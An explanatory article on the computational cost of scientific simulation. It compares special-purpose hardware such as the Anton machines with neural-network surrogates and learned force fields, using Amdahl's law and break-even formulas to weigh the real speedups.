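# Learned Models and Brute-Force Simulation: How Much Each Speeds Up Science

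## What simulation costs and the ways to reduce that cost

Computer simulation calculates how a physical system behaves from the equations that govern it. Biochemists use it to study how proteins change shape, and weather services use it to make forecasts. The simulation a researcher wants often requires more computing power than any laboratory has. One solution is to build faster computers. The extreme form is a special-purpose machine, whose chips do little besides one kind of simulation. The best known are the Anton machines of D. E. Shaw Research, a New York group that studies the motion of proteins. The other solution is to train a learned model, now nearly always a neural network, to predict the result of the simulation or an experiment.

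Both ways have made single calculations much faster. Whether this speeds up research is harder to determine, and depends a good deal on what takes up the computing time in a simulation.

### Half a trillion steps

The problem is clearest in molecular dynamics (MD), where a program moves every atom of a protein and the surrounding water forward in tiny time steps. At each step, the program computes the force on every atom from the current positions, converts the forces into accelerations, and moves the atoms (Jones, Allen and colleagues, 2022, *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules*).

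The steps are tiny because chemical bonds vibrate quickly. A bond between carbon and hydrogen completes one vibration in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a program that takes too few steps per vibration gives unreliable results. *ILVES*, a paper on methods for holding bonds rigid, gives five steps per vibration as the accepted minimum. *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024) gives a stricter minimum of ten, which means a step of 1 femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulations typically use steps of 2 femtoseconds.

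Much of what proteins do takes microseconds to milliseconds. At 2 femtoseconds a step, simulating one millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. These have to run one after another, because each step starts from the positions that the last one produced. Multiple processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but they can't simulate different parts of the millisecond at the same time. Whether the run is feasible therefore depends on how much real time each step takes. At a thousandth of a second per step, the run takes about sixteen years, and at a millionth, just under six days.

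A single MD run may not be enough. MD is chaotic, and Jones and colleagues point out that two runs with nearly identical starting points drift apart exponentially. A very long run may also not include the event of interest, even when researchers know roughly how long it tends to take. Researchers want averages over many arrangements of the atoms, and often need many runs to get them.

### What one step costs

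The price of a step depends on how the program gets the forces. A force field is a formula or model that gives the forces on atoms from their positions. The classical kind, which *In pursuit of an accurate spatial and temporal model of biomolecules* describes in plain terms, treats atoms as balls and chemical bonds as springs that cannot break. Its constants come partly from experiments and partly from quantum calculations on small fragments. For two atoms with no bond between them, a distance r apart, the energy has the form

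A/r¹² − C/r⁶ + k·q₁q₂/r

where A and C depend on the types of atom, q₁ and q₂ are their electric charges, and k is a constant.

This takes little computation for one pair, but 100,000 atoms make about five billion pairs. The first two terms fade so quickly with distance that programs ignore them beyond a cutoff of 10 to 14 ångströms (an ångström, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, is roughly the width of an atom). The electrical term fades too slowly for that, so programs usually calculate it with a method called particle mesh Ewald, which adds up nearby pairs directly and handles the distant charges together on a grid. The computation per step then grows only a little faster than the number of atoms.

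Classical force fields need little computation because they leave out the electrons. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum calculation of energies and forces, includes them and needs more. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DFT's computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, which in practice limits it to structures of a few hundred atoms. *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025), a project on magnesium, reports 13.5 processor-hours for a high-precision calculation on one arrangement of 8 atoms and 70 for one of 16.

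Air and water have too many atoms to simulate individually, so engineers and meteorologists use solvers for differential equations. A solver divides space into a grid and updates each cell from its neighbours at each time step. A finer grid needs more cells and also shorter steps, because nothing may cross more than one cell in a step. Halving the horizontal spacing of a weather model takes about eight times as much computation, because it requires four times as many grid columns and twice as many steps (*Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, 2024).

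Turbulence is even harder to simulate. The Reynolds number, which rises with the size and speed of a flow, indicates how much larger its largest eddies are than its smallest. According to *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed to resolve every eddy grows as the Reynolds number to the power 2.91, so a tenfold rise in the Reynolds number requires about 800 times as much computation. Long before neural networks, engineers avoided most of this growth by computing only the average flow and using a rough formula for all the turbulence. The computation then barely rises with the Reynolds number, but the results are less accurate, particularly where the flow separates from a surface.

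### Three factors, and which one each route reduces

The total cost of a simulation study is a product:

cost of one step × number of steps × number of cases

The cases may be different molecules, different wing shapes, or repeated runs of the same system. In drug discovery there can be very many, and Jones and colleagues mention commercial catalogues with tens of billions of compounds. Cases are easy to spread over many computers, but the steps within one case are not, so a laboratory that can run ten thousand short simulations on ten thousand ordinary chips cannot use those chips together to run one long simulation.

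Faster chips make each simulation step less expensive or quicker, but they don't reduce the number of steps. Special-purpose machines such as Anton mainly shorten the wait.

A learned force field also reduces the computing time per step. It is a neural network or similar model, trained on DFT results, that returns forces close to those of DFT in a small fraction of the time. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) explains why it is faster. The model writes the total energy as a sum of one contribution per atom, and each contribution depends only on nearby atoms, either within a cutoff distance or linked through a few intermediate atoms. Doubling the number of atoms therefore doubles the computing time, whereas with DFT the time would increase about eightfold. Compared with a classical force field, though, a learned one is usually more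 accurate but not faster, and the simulation still advances only about a femtosecond per step.

A learned sampler is a generative model, of the same broad family as image generators, that draws molecular structures directly instead of simulating the path between them step by step. One example is BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, which takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and returns a collection of shapes. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, report that it produces 1,000 structures of a 300-amino-acid protein in less than an hour. The sampler can suggest which shapes a protein takes and how often, but because its snapshots are independent, they don't show the order of events or how long a change from one shape to another takes. Zha and colleagues also review older ways to save steps. Coarse-graining lumps groups of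 atoms into single particles so that each step can cover more time, and enhanced sampling pushes the simulation away from shapes it has already visited.

Direct prediction produces the end result without running a simulation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model, predicts a protein's folded structure from its sequence with no time steps, and each prediction takes little enough computation that its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. However, it predicts only the structure. In Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* (2021), the biophysicist Ken Dill distinguishes predicting a protein's structure from understanding how it folds, and the second is closer to the purpose of an MD run.

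### Where the training data come from

Learned models differ in their training data, which matters as much as their speed. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), a comparison of models for chemistry and biology, includes both experimental and simulated data. The Protein Data Bank holds over 200,000 structures that laboratories determined by experiment, while OMol25 consists of DFT calculations, more than 140 million by the count of Levine and colleagues.

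A faster computer does not fix a bad force field. Dill told Physics Today that, without the right forces, a bigger computer "just gives the wrong answers a lot faster." A model trained on experiments can be right where a simulation would be wrong, because it is trained to match measured results. AlphaFold is mostly this kind of model. It learned from measured structures and from the evolutionary relationships between protein sequences, though its training also included some structures it had predicted itself.

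A surrogate is a model trained on a solver's output and used in the solver's place. Learned force fields are the standard example. A perfect surrogate of DFT reproduces DFT, including its mistakes. Training a surrogate also requires running the solver first. For magnesium, the 8,230 DFT calculations took about 356,000 processor-hours, and fitting the model took negligible compute by comparison. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports a similar result for potassium, with DFT taking about 95 percent of the total training compute. OMol25 took billions of processor-hours to generate, but Meta released the data for free, so later users don't have to repeat those calculations. For anyone who has to generate new data, the surrogate saves compute overall only after it has answered enough queries to make up for the compute spent on that data.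 This number of queries is the break-even count.

The computation that simulation requires also limits a surrogate's training data. *Surrogate Model for Heat Transfer Prediction in Impinging Jet Arrays* (2025) kept every training simulation below a Reynolds number of 2,000, mainly to limit computation. A hundred runs in that range take about 3 processor-years, compared with 25 at a Reynolds number of 10,000. The training data therefore leaves out the higher Reynolds numbers, where simulation takes more computation and a fast surrogate would help most.

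Physical constraints can sometimes keep a model accurate outside its training range. Li and colleagues trained a correction to a low-compute averaged-flow model on a flow over hills at a Reynolds number of 5,600, then tested it at up to 37,000. A version constrained to follow a known law for flow near walls kept almost the same error throughout. The unconstrained version fitted the training case about as well but got steadily worse as the Reynolds number rose. The tests covered only one family of flows with the same geometry, so they give little evidence about new shapes.

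Many models train on both simulated and experimental data. BioEmu's developers first trained it on AlphaFold's predicted structures, then on more than 200 milliseconds of MD and 500,000 measurements of protein stability. At 2 femtoseconds a step, 200 milliseconds of MD takes 10¹⁴ steps. Experimental data have their own biases, and Zha and colleagues found a likely effect of one. They used BioEmu to generate unbound structures of ten proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them. It produced both shapes for nine of the ten, but it favoured the bound shape, which should be less stable without a binding partner. The collections of known and predicted structures are also skewed towards bound shapes.

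### Amdahl's law

A speedup of a thousand on one calculation can mean very little for the whole job. The argument goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl; Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was writing about parallel computers, but the arithmetic fits any task with several parts. If a part that takes a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole becomes faster by

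1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which a step that takes 20% of a job's time (f = 0.2) runs 20 times faster (s = 20). The whole job then runs 1/(0.8 + 0.01), or about 1.235, times as fast. If the step took no time at all, the job would still run only 1.25 times as fast.

People misjudge how much a faster routine will speed up a whole program because the time per call is easy to measure and the routine's share of the running time is not. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) report making this mistake in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*. They wanted to replace the physics routine that took longest per call in a code that simulates collapsing stars, and had planned on a speedup of up to 2.7 times. When they timed the whole program, the routine took 16.9 percent of the time on the processor that limits the overall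 speed, which caps the speedup at about 1.2 times. Their network was 5.8 times faster per call, but the full simulation ran at about the same speed as before. They note that a learned weather model avoids this limit because it replaces the solver's entire time step.

The per-query speedup is the solver's time for one answer divided by the learned model's time for one answer. The end-to-end speedup compares total times for a whole task, including data generation, training and all the work the model doesn't replace. Either speedup can be overstated if the baseline, the conventional method used for comparison, is slower than the best one available at the same accuracy.

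### What would count as faster science

The same formula applies to research projects, in which most steps are not calculations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a cycle in which a scientist forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises beliefs. A predictive model usually takes over one part of that cycle, on a problem and with a measure of success that people chose. Developing a drug takes nearly a decade on average. If calculation took up one year out of ten, making it instant would save only that year.

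Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it holds the rest of the work fixed. A good prediction can change that work, for instance by helping a laboratory decide which experiments to skip. Speed also lets people do more instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work with AI, treating the part that needs fresh human thought as the part that stays slow. It acknowledges that the time saved can go into solving more routine problems, which it calls Gustafson's law. Some simulations were infeasible before, so a ratio of old to new run times is meaningless for them.

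The reasonable test of whether faster calculation speeds up science is whether researchers settle questions sooner, or settle more of them with the same people and money, than they would have without it. Settling a question has to include checking against experiment, because untested predictions have not yet answered anything. A benchmark timing is evidence about one factor in that outcome, and an end-to-end speedup is better evidence, but neither directly measures how many questions researchers settle or how soon.

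## The measured record of machines built for one simulation

More than 20 percent of the workload on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers goes to simulating how atoms and molecules move, according to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematicians Unleash Multifold Speed Boost for Supercomputer Simulations of Molecules* (2026). Most of that work repeats one small calculation, the force between two particles. A chip that does little else can omit most of a general processor's circuitry and use the space to do more of these calculations at once. A few groups have built such chips since 1989.

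### From stars to proteins

The oldest line of these machines began in astronomy. In a simulated galaxy every star pulls on every other, so ten times as many stars need about a hundred times as much computation. In April 1989 a group at the University of Tokyo began building a computer to calculate these forces, and by September it had finished GRAPE-1, short for "gravity pipe". According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *GRAPE Gravitational Calculation Machine*, an ordinary host computer sent the stars' positions to GRAPE, which returned the combined force on each star, and the host then moved the stars. GRAPE-1 was a single board of about 100 commercial chips. Later machines used chips the group designed itself, and GRAPE-6, finished in 2001, used 2,048 of them to reach 64 trillion operations per second.

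The electrical force between two atoms falls off with the square of the distance, as gravity does, so the same design suits molecules. The molecular version, MDGRAPE, also started in Tokyo, and the Japanese research institute RIKEN then continued the series. RIKEN's MDGRAPE-2 reached 75 trillion operations per second in 2002. For MDGRAPE-3, Taiji, Narumi and colleagues (2003) planned a cluster of PCs with added chips, each designed to compute the forces between unbonded atoms at 165 billion operations per second.

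Operations per second are a poor guide to how much time a machine can simulate. Before Anton, the longest published run on special-purpose hardware covered one microsecond of simulated time, on MDGRAPE-3 in 2007. RIKEN (2019) reports that the next machine, MDGRAPE-4A, simulates about 1.1 microseconds a day for 100,000 atoms of protein and water. Ten years earlier, Anton 1 had simulated 5.8 microseconds a day for a system of nearly that size. *RISC-V based special-purpose computer for Molecular Dynamics simulations*, a talk about MDGRAPE-4A, reports that design of a successor has begun.

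### How Anton 1 got its speed

The first full Anton machine, with 512 chips, started running in October 2008. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, by its designers Shaw, Dror and colleagues (2009), reports a speed of 16.4 simulated microseconds per day on a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, the protein dihydrofolate reductase in water. The best published result on an ordinary cluster was 0.471 microseconds per day, and most researchers got about 0.1 because they could not justify using so many processors for one run.

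Amdahl's law limits the speedup from computing pair forces in dedicated hardware. Shaw and colleagues found that short-range pair forces took 64 percent of the computing time for each time step on an ordinary processor core. A machine that computed those forces instantly but left everything else unchanged would run only 2.8 times as fast. The group therefore changed the algorithm to suit the chip.

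The programmer can choose how much of the electrical force to add up pair by pair and how much to leave to the grid. Widening the cutoff from 9 to 13 ångströms allows a grid with half as many points along each side, which moves work from the grid to the pairs. This change raises the time per step on the ordinary core from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds. On Anton, where pairs take almost no time, it cuts the step from 39.2 to 15.4 microseconds. The group also expressed the transfer between atoms and grid points as a pair interaction, so the circuits that compute pairs could do that too. After these changes, the tasks left for Anton's programmable processors made up only 4 percent of the ordinary core's workload.

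The circuits are hardwired pipelines, 32 to a chip. Each takes in two positions, looks up the force for the distance between them in a table, and passes the result on without fetching any instructions. Small filter units in front of each pipeline discard pairs that lie beyond the cutoff. The pipelines use fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, instead of the floating-point numbers of ordinary processors. A 32-bit fixed-point adder takes up about a tenth of the chip area of a floating-point one.

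Fixed-point sums also come out the same in any order, unlike floating-point sums. The group ran one simulation forward for 400 million steps, reversed every velocity, ran it for another 400 million, and recovered the starting positions to the last bit. This is a severe test of the hardware because the system is chaotic. Exact reproducibility also lets researchers save the output at long intervals and later re-run a short stretch to see it in detail, as Moraes (2019) explains in *Drinking from a firehose*, a talk from D. E. Shaw Research.

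### Why more ordinary processors don't help

That cluster result of 0.471 microseconds per day came from 512 eight-core machines, and the program used only two cores on each. The simulation slowed down with more cores or more machines.

The reason is communication. When the test system is spread over 512 machines, each has about 46 atoms and can compute the forces on them very quickly. But atoms near the edge of one machine's region interact with atoms in the next, so the machines have to exchange positions at every step and wait for them to arrive. Adding machines shortens the arithmetic but not the wait. A message took microseconds on a commodity network. It took tens of nanoseconds on Anton 1, and messages as small as four bytes were efficient, so each chip could send thousands of them in a single step.

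The gap matters more as time steps get shorter. Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, measured 55 nanoseconds for a message between neighbouring Anton 3 chips, against 99 on Anton 2. A message takes 490 nanoseconds on the network of Japan's Fugaku, which is also custom-built, and about 1,000 on InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network. Anton 3 at its fastest finishes a whole time step in about 1,000 nanoseconds, so a single InfiniBand message would take about as long as the whole step.

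Anton has the same problem to a lesser degree. A quarter of the Anton 1 machine, 128 chips, simulated 7.5 microseconds of the test system per day, so using four times as many chips made the simulation just over twice as fast.

### Anton 2 and Anton 3

Shaw, Grossman and colleagues (2014) reported in *Anton 2* that the machine simulated 85 microseconds a day for the same 23,558 atoms, and several microseconds a day for systems of millions of atoms. Anton 3 followed in 2020, and Shaw, Adams and colleagues (2021) reported in *Anton 3* that a 512-chip machine simulated over 100 microseconds a day for a million atoms.

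Much of this came from ordinary progress in chip manufacturing. The Anton 1 chip had 0.2 billion transistors and drew 30 watts, while the Anton 3 chip has 31.8 billion and draws 360 (Adams, Batson and colleagues, *The Anton 3 ASIC*, 2021). The rest came from further specialization. The number of atoms within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, and the force from each falls with the square of the distance, so most pairs inside the cutoff are far apart and exert only weak forces on each other. Anton 3 sends nearby pairs to a large, precise pipeline and distant ones to smaller, less precise pipelines. The large pipeline is 23 bits wide and the small ones are 14, and three small ones fit in the area of a large one, according to Sussman's university lecture *Anton3 and more Molecular Dynamics*. The chip also has a dedicated unit for the forces along chemical bonds, because calculating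 them had become a bottleneck.

Shim and colleagues report that an Anton 3 chip computes pair forces about 24 times as fast as an Anton 2 chip, but can exchange data with other chips only about twice as fast. They partly addressed this gap with compression. Atoms barely move in one step, so two linked chips can each store the last positions and send only the changes. Together with a compact encoding for small numbers, this can halve the traffic.

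The chip has programmable processors as well as hardwired circuits. *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2024) explains that the processors are there partly because the designers can't be sure which algorithms they will want later or which of their own contain bugs.

| Machine | Year | Atoms | Simulated microseconds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cluster, 512 machines | 2008 | 23,558 | 0.47 |
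| Anton 1, 512 chips | 2008 | 23,558 | 16.4 |
| Anton 2, 512 chips | 2013 | 23,558 | 85 |
| One high-end graphics processor | 2019 | 23,558 | 1.2 |
| MDGRAPE-4A, 512 chips | 2019 | about 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Anton 3, 512 chips | 2020 | about 24,000 | about 210 |
| Anton 3, 512 chips | 2020 | 1,000,000 | over 100 |

The figure of 210 microseconds per day is converted from a step rate. *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (Santos, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives Anton 3's highest reported rate as 980,000 steps per second for 24,000 atoms, and the Anton benchmarks use steps of 2.5 femtoseconds. At 328,000 atoms, a system fourteen times larger, the rate falls by only about a fifth, to 770,000. Anton 3 mainly makes larger systems practical. On a small protein it is only about 2.5 times as fast as Anton 2, which was five times as fast as Anton 1. Mackenzie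 and colleagues report that Anton 3 does best between 500,000 and 6 million atoms, where it is about ten times as fast as Anton 2.

Anton 2's speed advantage depends on which ordinary computer it is compared with. Its designers put it at 180 times the speed of any general-purpose machine. Dividing Anton 2's 85 microseconds of simulated time per day by 180 gives 0.47, the rate of a 512-machine cluster in 2008. Moraes uses the same rate for the supercomputer in a table of how long one millisecond of the test system would take: 2,123 days on the supercomputer, 806 on a top-end graphics processor of 2019, 55 on Anton 1 and 12 on Anton 2. By 2019, a single graphics processor was faster than the 512-machine cluster, and Anton 2 was 67 times as fast as that processor.

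Based on the same table, 512 of those graphics processors, each running a separate simulation, would together cover about 635 microseconds of simulated time a day, more than seven times what Anton 2 covers with 512 chips. Anton 2's advantage is that it simulates all of its microseconds in a single run.

Adam Butts, a designer of Anton 3, told the trade publication The Next Platform in 2021 that the chip was about 20 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 graphics processor running the same program. He also said that one Anton 3 chip was faster than the whole 512-chip Anton 1 on most sizes of system, while using a fiftieth of the power. The full Anton 3 machine draws about 400 kilowatts. At 100 microseconds a day, it uses at most 96 kilowatt-hours to simulate a million atoms for one microsecond. Its designers put its energy use at about a tenth of what any other machine needed. Ordinary hardware and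 software have both improved since then. In June 2026, the Simons Foundation announced a new algorithm that makes these simulations several times faster on ordinary supercomputers.

### What the long runs found

Anton's best-known run simulated bovine pancreatic trypsin inhibitor (BPTI), a small protein that was also the subject of the first protein simulation, in 1977. Anton's run covered 1,031 microseconds, over 100 million times as long as the 9.2 picoseconds covered in 1977. The system had 892 protein atoms, 6 chloride ions and 4,215 water molecules. Anton simulated 9.8 microseconds a day, so the run took about 105 days. The previous record, 10 microseconds for another small protein, had taken an ordinary supercomputer over three months, so Anton simulated a period about 100 times as long in roughly the same time.

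BPTI stayed for long periods in one of a few distinct states, so a run of a few microseconds would have captured little of this behavior. UC San Diego later reported that its researchers had found the same five long-lived states on a graphics processor that cost about $500, using a modified form of simulation that speeds up changes of shape. This is strong evidence that finding a protein's states doesn't require an Anton, though the researchers could check their list only because Anton's had come first. The modified method also distorts time, so it is a poor guide to how long the protein stays in each state.

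Folding is a harder test, because the force field has to lead a loose chain to the right structure. Shaw and colleagues simulated a viral protein called gpW for 236 microseconds, at a temperature where it is folded about half the time in experiments, and saw it partly unfold and fold again. Moraes cites a larger study, by Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues in *Science* in 2011, in which 12 proteins folded reversibly and matched their known structures in atomic detail. The simulations covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond per protein, and all used the same force field. Most of the proteins folded by one dominant route, with the parts of the structure forming in a similar order each time.

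These folding simulations are probably the best evidence that long simulations can get the physics right. Researchers already knew the proteins' folded shapes, so the simulations added the route by which each protein reached its shape. But the proteins were small, and the researchers had picked them because they fold quickly. Most proteins are larger and many fold far more slowly, so the result doesn't establish that the same force field would work for them. Researchers have since used the runs as test data for learned samplers.

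In drug design, the useful discoveries are often pockets, places on a protein where a small molecule can bind. Some open only briefly, so a structure measured in a laboratory may not show them. The Next Platform (2023) describes a talk in which David Shaw showed a target with no visible opening until a simulation revealed one. Moraes lists other Anton studies on how the drug memantine blocks a receptor channel in nerve cells and how proteins find and bind each other.

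In the same 2023 talk, Shaw said that six drugs had reached human trials. D. E. Shaw Research had developed two alone and four with Relay Therapeutics, a company that looks for drugs by studying how proteins move. Six is a respectable number for a small research group, but it is weak evidence of how much the simulations helped, because each drug also took chemistry and laboratory testing, and nobody knows how many the same people would have found with ordinary computers. Reaching trials is also an early milestone, since most drugs that enter them are never approved.

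### One core for every atom

A striking recent speed record in materials science comes from the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single silicon chip the size of a dinner plate with nearly a million small processor cores. The chip is programmable, and Cerebras sells it mainly for AI. Santos and colleagues, from Cerebras and three US national laboratories, gave each atom its own core. They placed neighbouring atoms on neighbouring cores, and the cores swap atoms to keep this arrangement as the atoms move.

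"Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System" reports a simulation of 800,000 tantalum atoms on a Cerebras chip the size of a silicon wafer. The chip ran 274,000 steps per second, 179 times the rate of Frontier, a supercomputer built from graphics processors. At 2 femtoseconds per step, that is about 47 microseconds of simulated time a day. In a month the chip would simulate more than a millisecond, and Frontier about 8 microseconds.

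This works so well because of the force field, which also limits where it works. Each atom's energy depends on its distance to nearby atoms and on how densely they surround it, and these terms are zero beyond a short cutoff, so a core only needs data from cores close by. The tantalum test has no long-range electrical forces, which Anton computes using a grid covering the whole system. The team also ruled out learned force fields because they needed too much computation for runs this long.

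The test crystals had no defects either. The team wants to study how the boundaries between crystal grains evolve in tungsten, which lines the walls of some fusion reactors and tends to be brittle. The paper measures speed and does not answer that question. Still, the wafer achieved its speed with programmable cores, which suggests that fast communication between cores matters as much as hardwired arithmetic.

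### Limits that speed does not remove

At 100 microseconds of simulated time a day, one millisecond takes 10 days and one second takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A machine ten times as fast would still need nearly three years for one run of one molecule. Some proteins take seconds to fold or change shape, and no special-purpose machine is close to simulating them for that long.

D. E. Shaw Research does not seem to have announced a successor to Anton 3. It finished its three Anton chip designs in 2007, 2012 and 2020, so long gaps are normal. The Next Platform reported in 2021 that the hardware team had just under 40 people, and that David Shaw pays for it himself and does not sell the machines. Few outside researchers can use one. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has hosted an Anton for academic use since 2010, and in 2025 it received a 64-chip Anton 3, an eighth of the full size.

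Researchers can use the third-generation Anton supercomputer for free, but they request more time than is available. According to the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026), 60 research groups asked for a total of 483 days when 330 were available. The committee gave time to 54 groups, 26 of which got less than they requested, and no group got more than 9.1 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *$3.15M from NIH To Fund Operation of Third-Generation Anton Supercomputer* gives the running cost as $3.15 million over five years. If the 330 days are roughly a year's supply, each costs about $1,900, not counting the cost of designing and building the chips.

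On the first Pittsburgh machine, 127 investigators completed 277 projects between 2010 and 2016, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Anton 2 Supercomputer Operational at PSC*, and had published over 170 papers from them when Anton 2 arrived. By 2024 the total was over 440 papers. A committee picks the strongest proposals, so these groups would probably have been productive anyway.

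The force field is a different kind of limit, because longer runs do not average out its errors. Shaw and colleagues compared Anton's forces with a very precise calculation and found errors below one part in 10,000, ten times better than the usual standard. They also simulated a protein called GB3 for a microsecond on both Anton and an ordinary cluster. The two runs gave similar estimates of how much each amino acid moves, and both were close to laboratory measurements. The machine therefore adds almost no error of its own, but the force field can still give wrong results. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the relative stability of two shapes changes the ratio of their populations tenfold, and a longer run only estimates that wrong ratio more precisely. The group saw exposing such errors as one use of long runs, since a protein may keep the right shape for a microsecond but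 drift to the wrong one over a hundred.

Anton also works on very few molecules at a time. Its operators can split the machine, and Sussman mentions eight simulations running side by side on 64 chips each. This suits a study of a few variants of one protein but not a search through a chemical catalogue. At 100 microseconds a day, simulating each of 10 billion compounds for one microsecond would take about 270,000 years.

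## When a learned model repays its training: cost formulas and tests against strong solvers

Anton's designers had to build chips before the machine could save any time. A surrogate also takes work upfront, because people must generate data and train it, and whether that work is worthwhile depends mainly on how many answers they want from it afterwards.

### The break-even count

Suppose a group generates N_tr training solutions with a solver, at a cost of c_gen each, and spends C_train on training and tuning a network. Each query to the network then costs c_nn. The alternative is to run a conventional solver for every query at a cost of c_cl, where c_cl is the cost of a solve that is as accurate as the network and no more. After N queries the two approaches have cost the same if

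N_tr·c_gen + C_train + N·c_nn = N·c_cl

The N that satisfies this equation is the break-even count. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend that papers on learned solvers report it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, put it in a more convenient form by measuring every cost in conventional solves:

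N* = (γ·N_tr + τ) / (1 − 1/S)

- N* is the break-even count, and N_tr is the number of training solutions.
- γ (gamma) is c_gen/c_cl, the cost of one training solution in conventional solves. It is above 1 when the training data come from a slower, more precise run than the network's accuracy would call for.
- τ (tau) is C_train/c_cl, the cost of training in the same unit.
- S is c_cl/c_nn, the per-query speedup. If S is 1 or less, the network never breaks even.

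The formula gives a lower bound on N*. Each query saves less than one conventional solve, because the network takes some time to run. Generating the training data takes as much computation as γ·N_tr solves. So if each training run takes at least as much computation as a conventional solve (γ ≥ 1), N* is always larger than N_tr. A surrogate trained on 10,000 such simulations has to answer more than 10,000 queries before it saves any computation, however fast it is.

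The speedup itself has surprisingly little direct effect. The factor 1/(1 − 1/S) is 1.11 when the network is 10 times as fast as the solver and 1.01 when it is 100 times as fast, so with a fixed training budget a further gain in speed hardly changes N*. Speed does matter indirectly, because training consists mostly of running the network on examples, and a faster network is usually quicker to train. Huang and colleagues express this as τ = E·N_tr/S, where E is the training time per example divided by the time for one query. Substituting it gives

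N*/N_tr = (γ·S + E) / (S − 1)

They measured E at 360 to 1,300 for one network. With E that large, making the network faster keeps lowering the break-even count until the network is roughly a thousand times as fast as the solver.

### A 440-fold speedup that saved a third of the time

*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) introduced one of the most cited surrogates for fluid equations. The model learns a rule that takes any starting state from a family of flows to the resulting solution, whereas a conventional solver works out one flow at a time. It is called a Fourier operator because part of its calculation works on the waves that make up the flow.

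*Neural Operator* (2021), a longer paper from the same group, tested the network on a task that needs many solves, inferring the possible starting states of a flow from observations of it. The method repeatedly proposes a starting state, computes the flow and compares it with the observations. The group ran 30,000 of these computations and discarded the first 5,000 as a warm-up. On a graphics processor, each computation took 0.005 seconds with the network and 2.2 seconds with the solver, a per-query speedup of 440. The whole job took 2.5 minutes with the network and over 18 hours with the solver.

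Generating the data and training the network had taken another 12 hours. With that time included, the job took about 12 hours instead of 18, an end-to-end speedup of about 1.5. The network breaks even after roughly 20,000 queries (12 hours divided by the 2.195 seconds saved per query), and this job made about 10,000 more than that.

The network's end-to-end speedup increases if the group has more jobs of the same kind. A second set of observations would take another 2.5 minutes with the network or another 18 hours with the solver. After ten sets the speedup would be about 15, as long as the new flows resemble the training data.

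Generating the training data also took longer than this comparison required. Huang and colleagues point out that the group computed its training flows with time steps of 0.0001, while the solver it timed used steps of 0.02, the largest that kept the solution stable. Each training simulation therefore took 200 times as many steps as a solve that the network replaced.

Published speedups usually leave out data generation and training. Huang and colleagues list speedups of 45,000 for weather forecasting, 26,000 for car aerodynamics and 700,000 for underground storage of carbon dioxide, all calculated without either. Shateri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion*, found the same problem in models of burning fuel. Papers measured speedup against a detailed solver, a simplified table or another surrogate, often on different hardware and without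 the training time.

### Why finer grids made matters worse

People often expect surrogates to compare better with solvers as the grid gets finer, because a solver's work grows steeply. Huang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through ground that is more permeable in some places than others. They used a square with patches of two permeabilities, a standard benchmark for learned solvers that the Fourier neural operator's developers had also used.

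They trained that network on between 100 and 2,000 solutions at each of four grid sizes, three times each, on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor. They compared it with a well-tuned conventional solver running on one core of a desktop processor. For each trained network, they found the coarsest grid on which the solver was at least as accurate as the network, and used the solver's time on that grid as the baseline.

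| Grid | One network query (ms) | One solve on the same grid (ms) | Break-even, 100 training solutions | Break-even, 1,000 | Break-even, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.68 | 8.9 | 5,600 | 31,000 | 62,000 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.78 | 24 | 35,000 | 34,000 | 67,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 2.6 | 101 | 700,000 | 150,000 | 290,000 |
| 512 × 512 | about 9.6 | 437 | never | 920,000 | 1,800,000 |

The networks trained on 100 solutions had errors of about 5 percent, and those trained on 1,000 had errors below 1 percent. No network with an error below 1 percent broke even before 31,000 queries.

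Training took about 97 percent of the upfront time. On the smallest grid with 1,000 solutions, the published timings imply that training took only about four minutes. But a conventional solve took 8.9 milliseconds, so the solver could have run more than 27,000 times in those four minutes.

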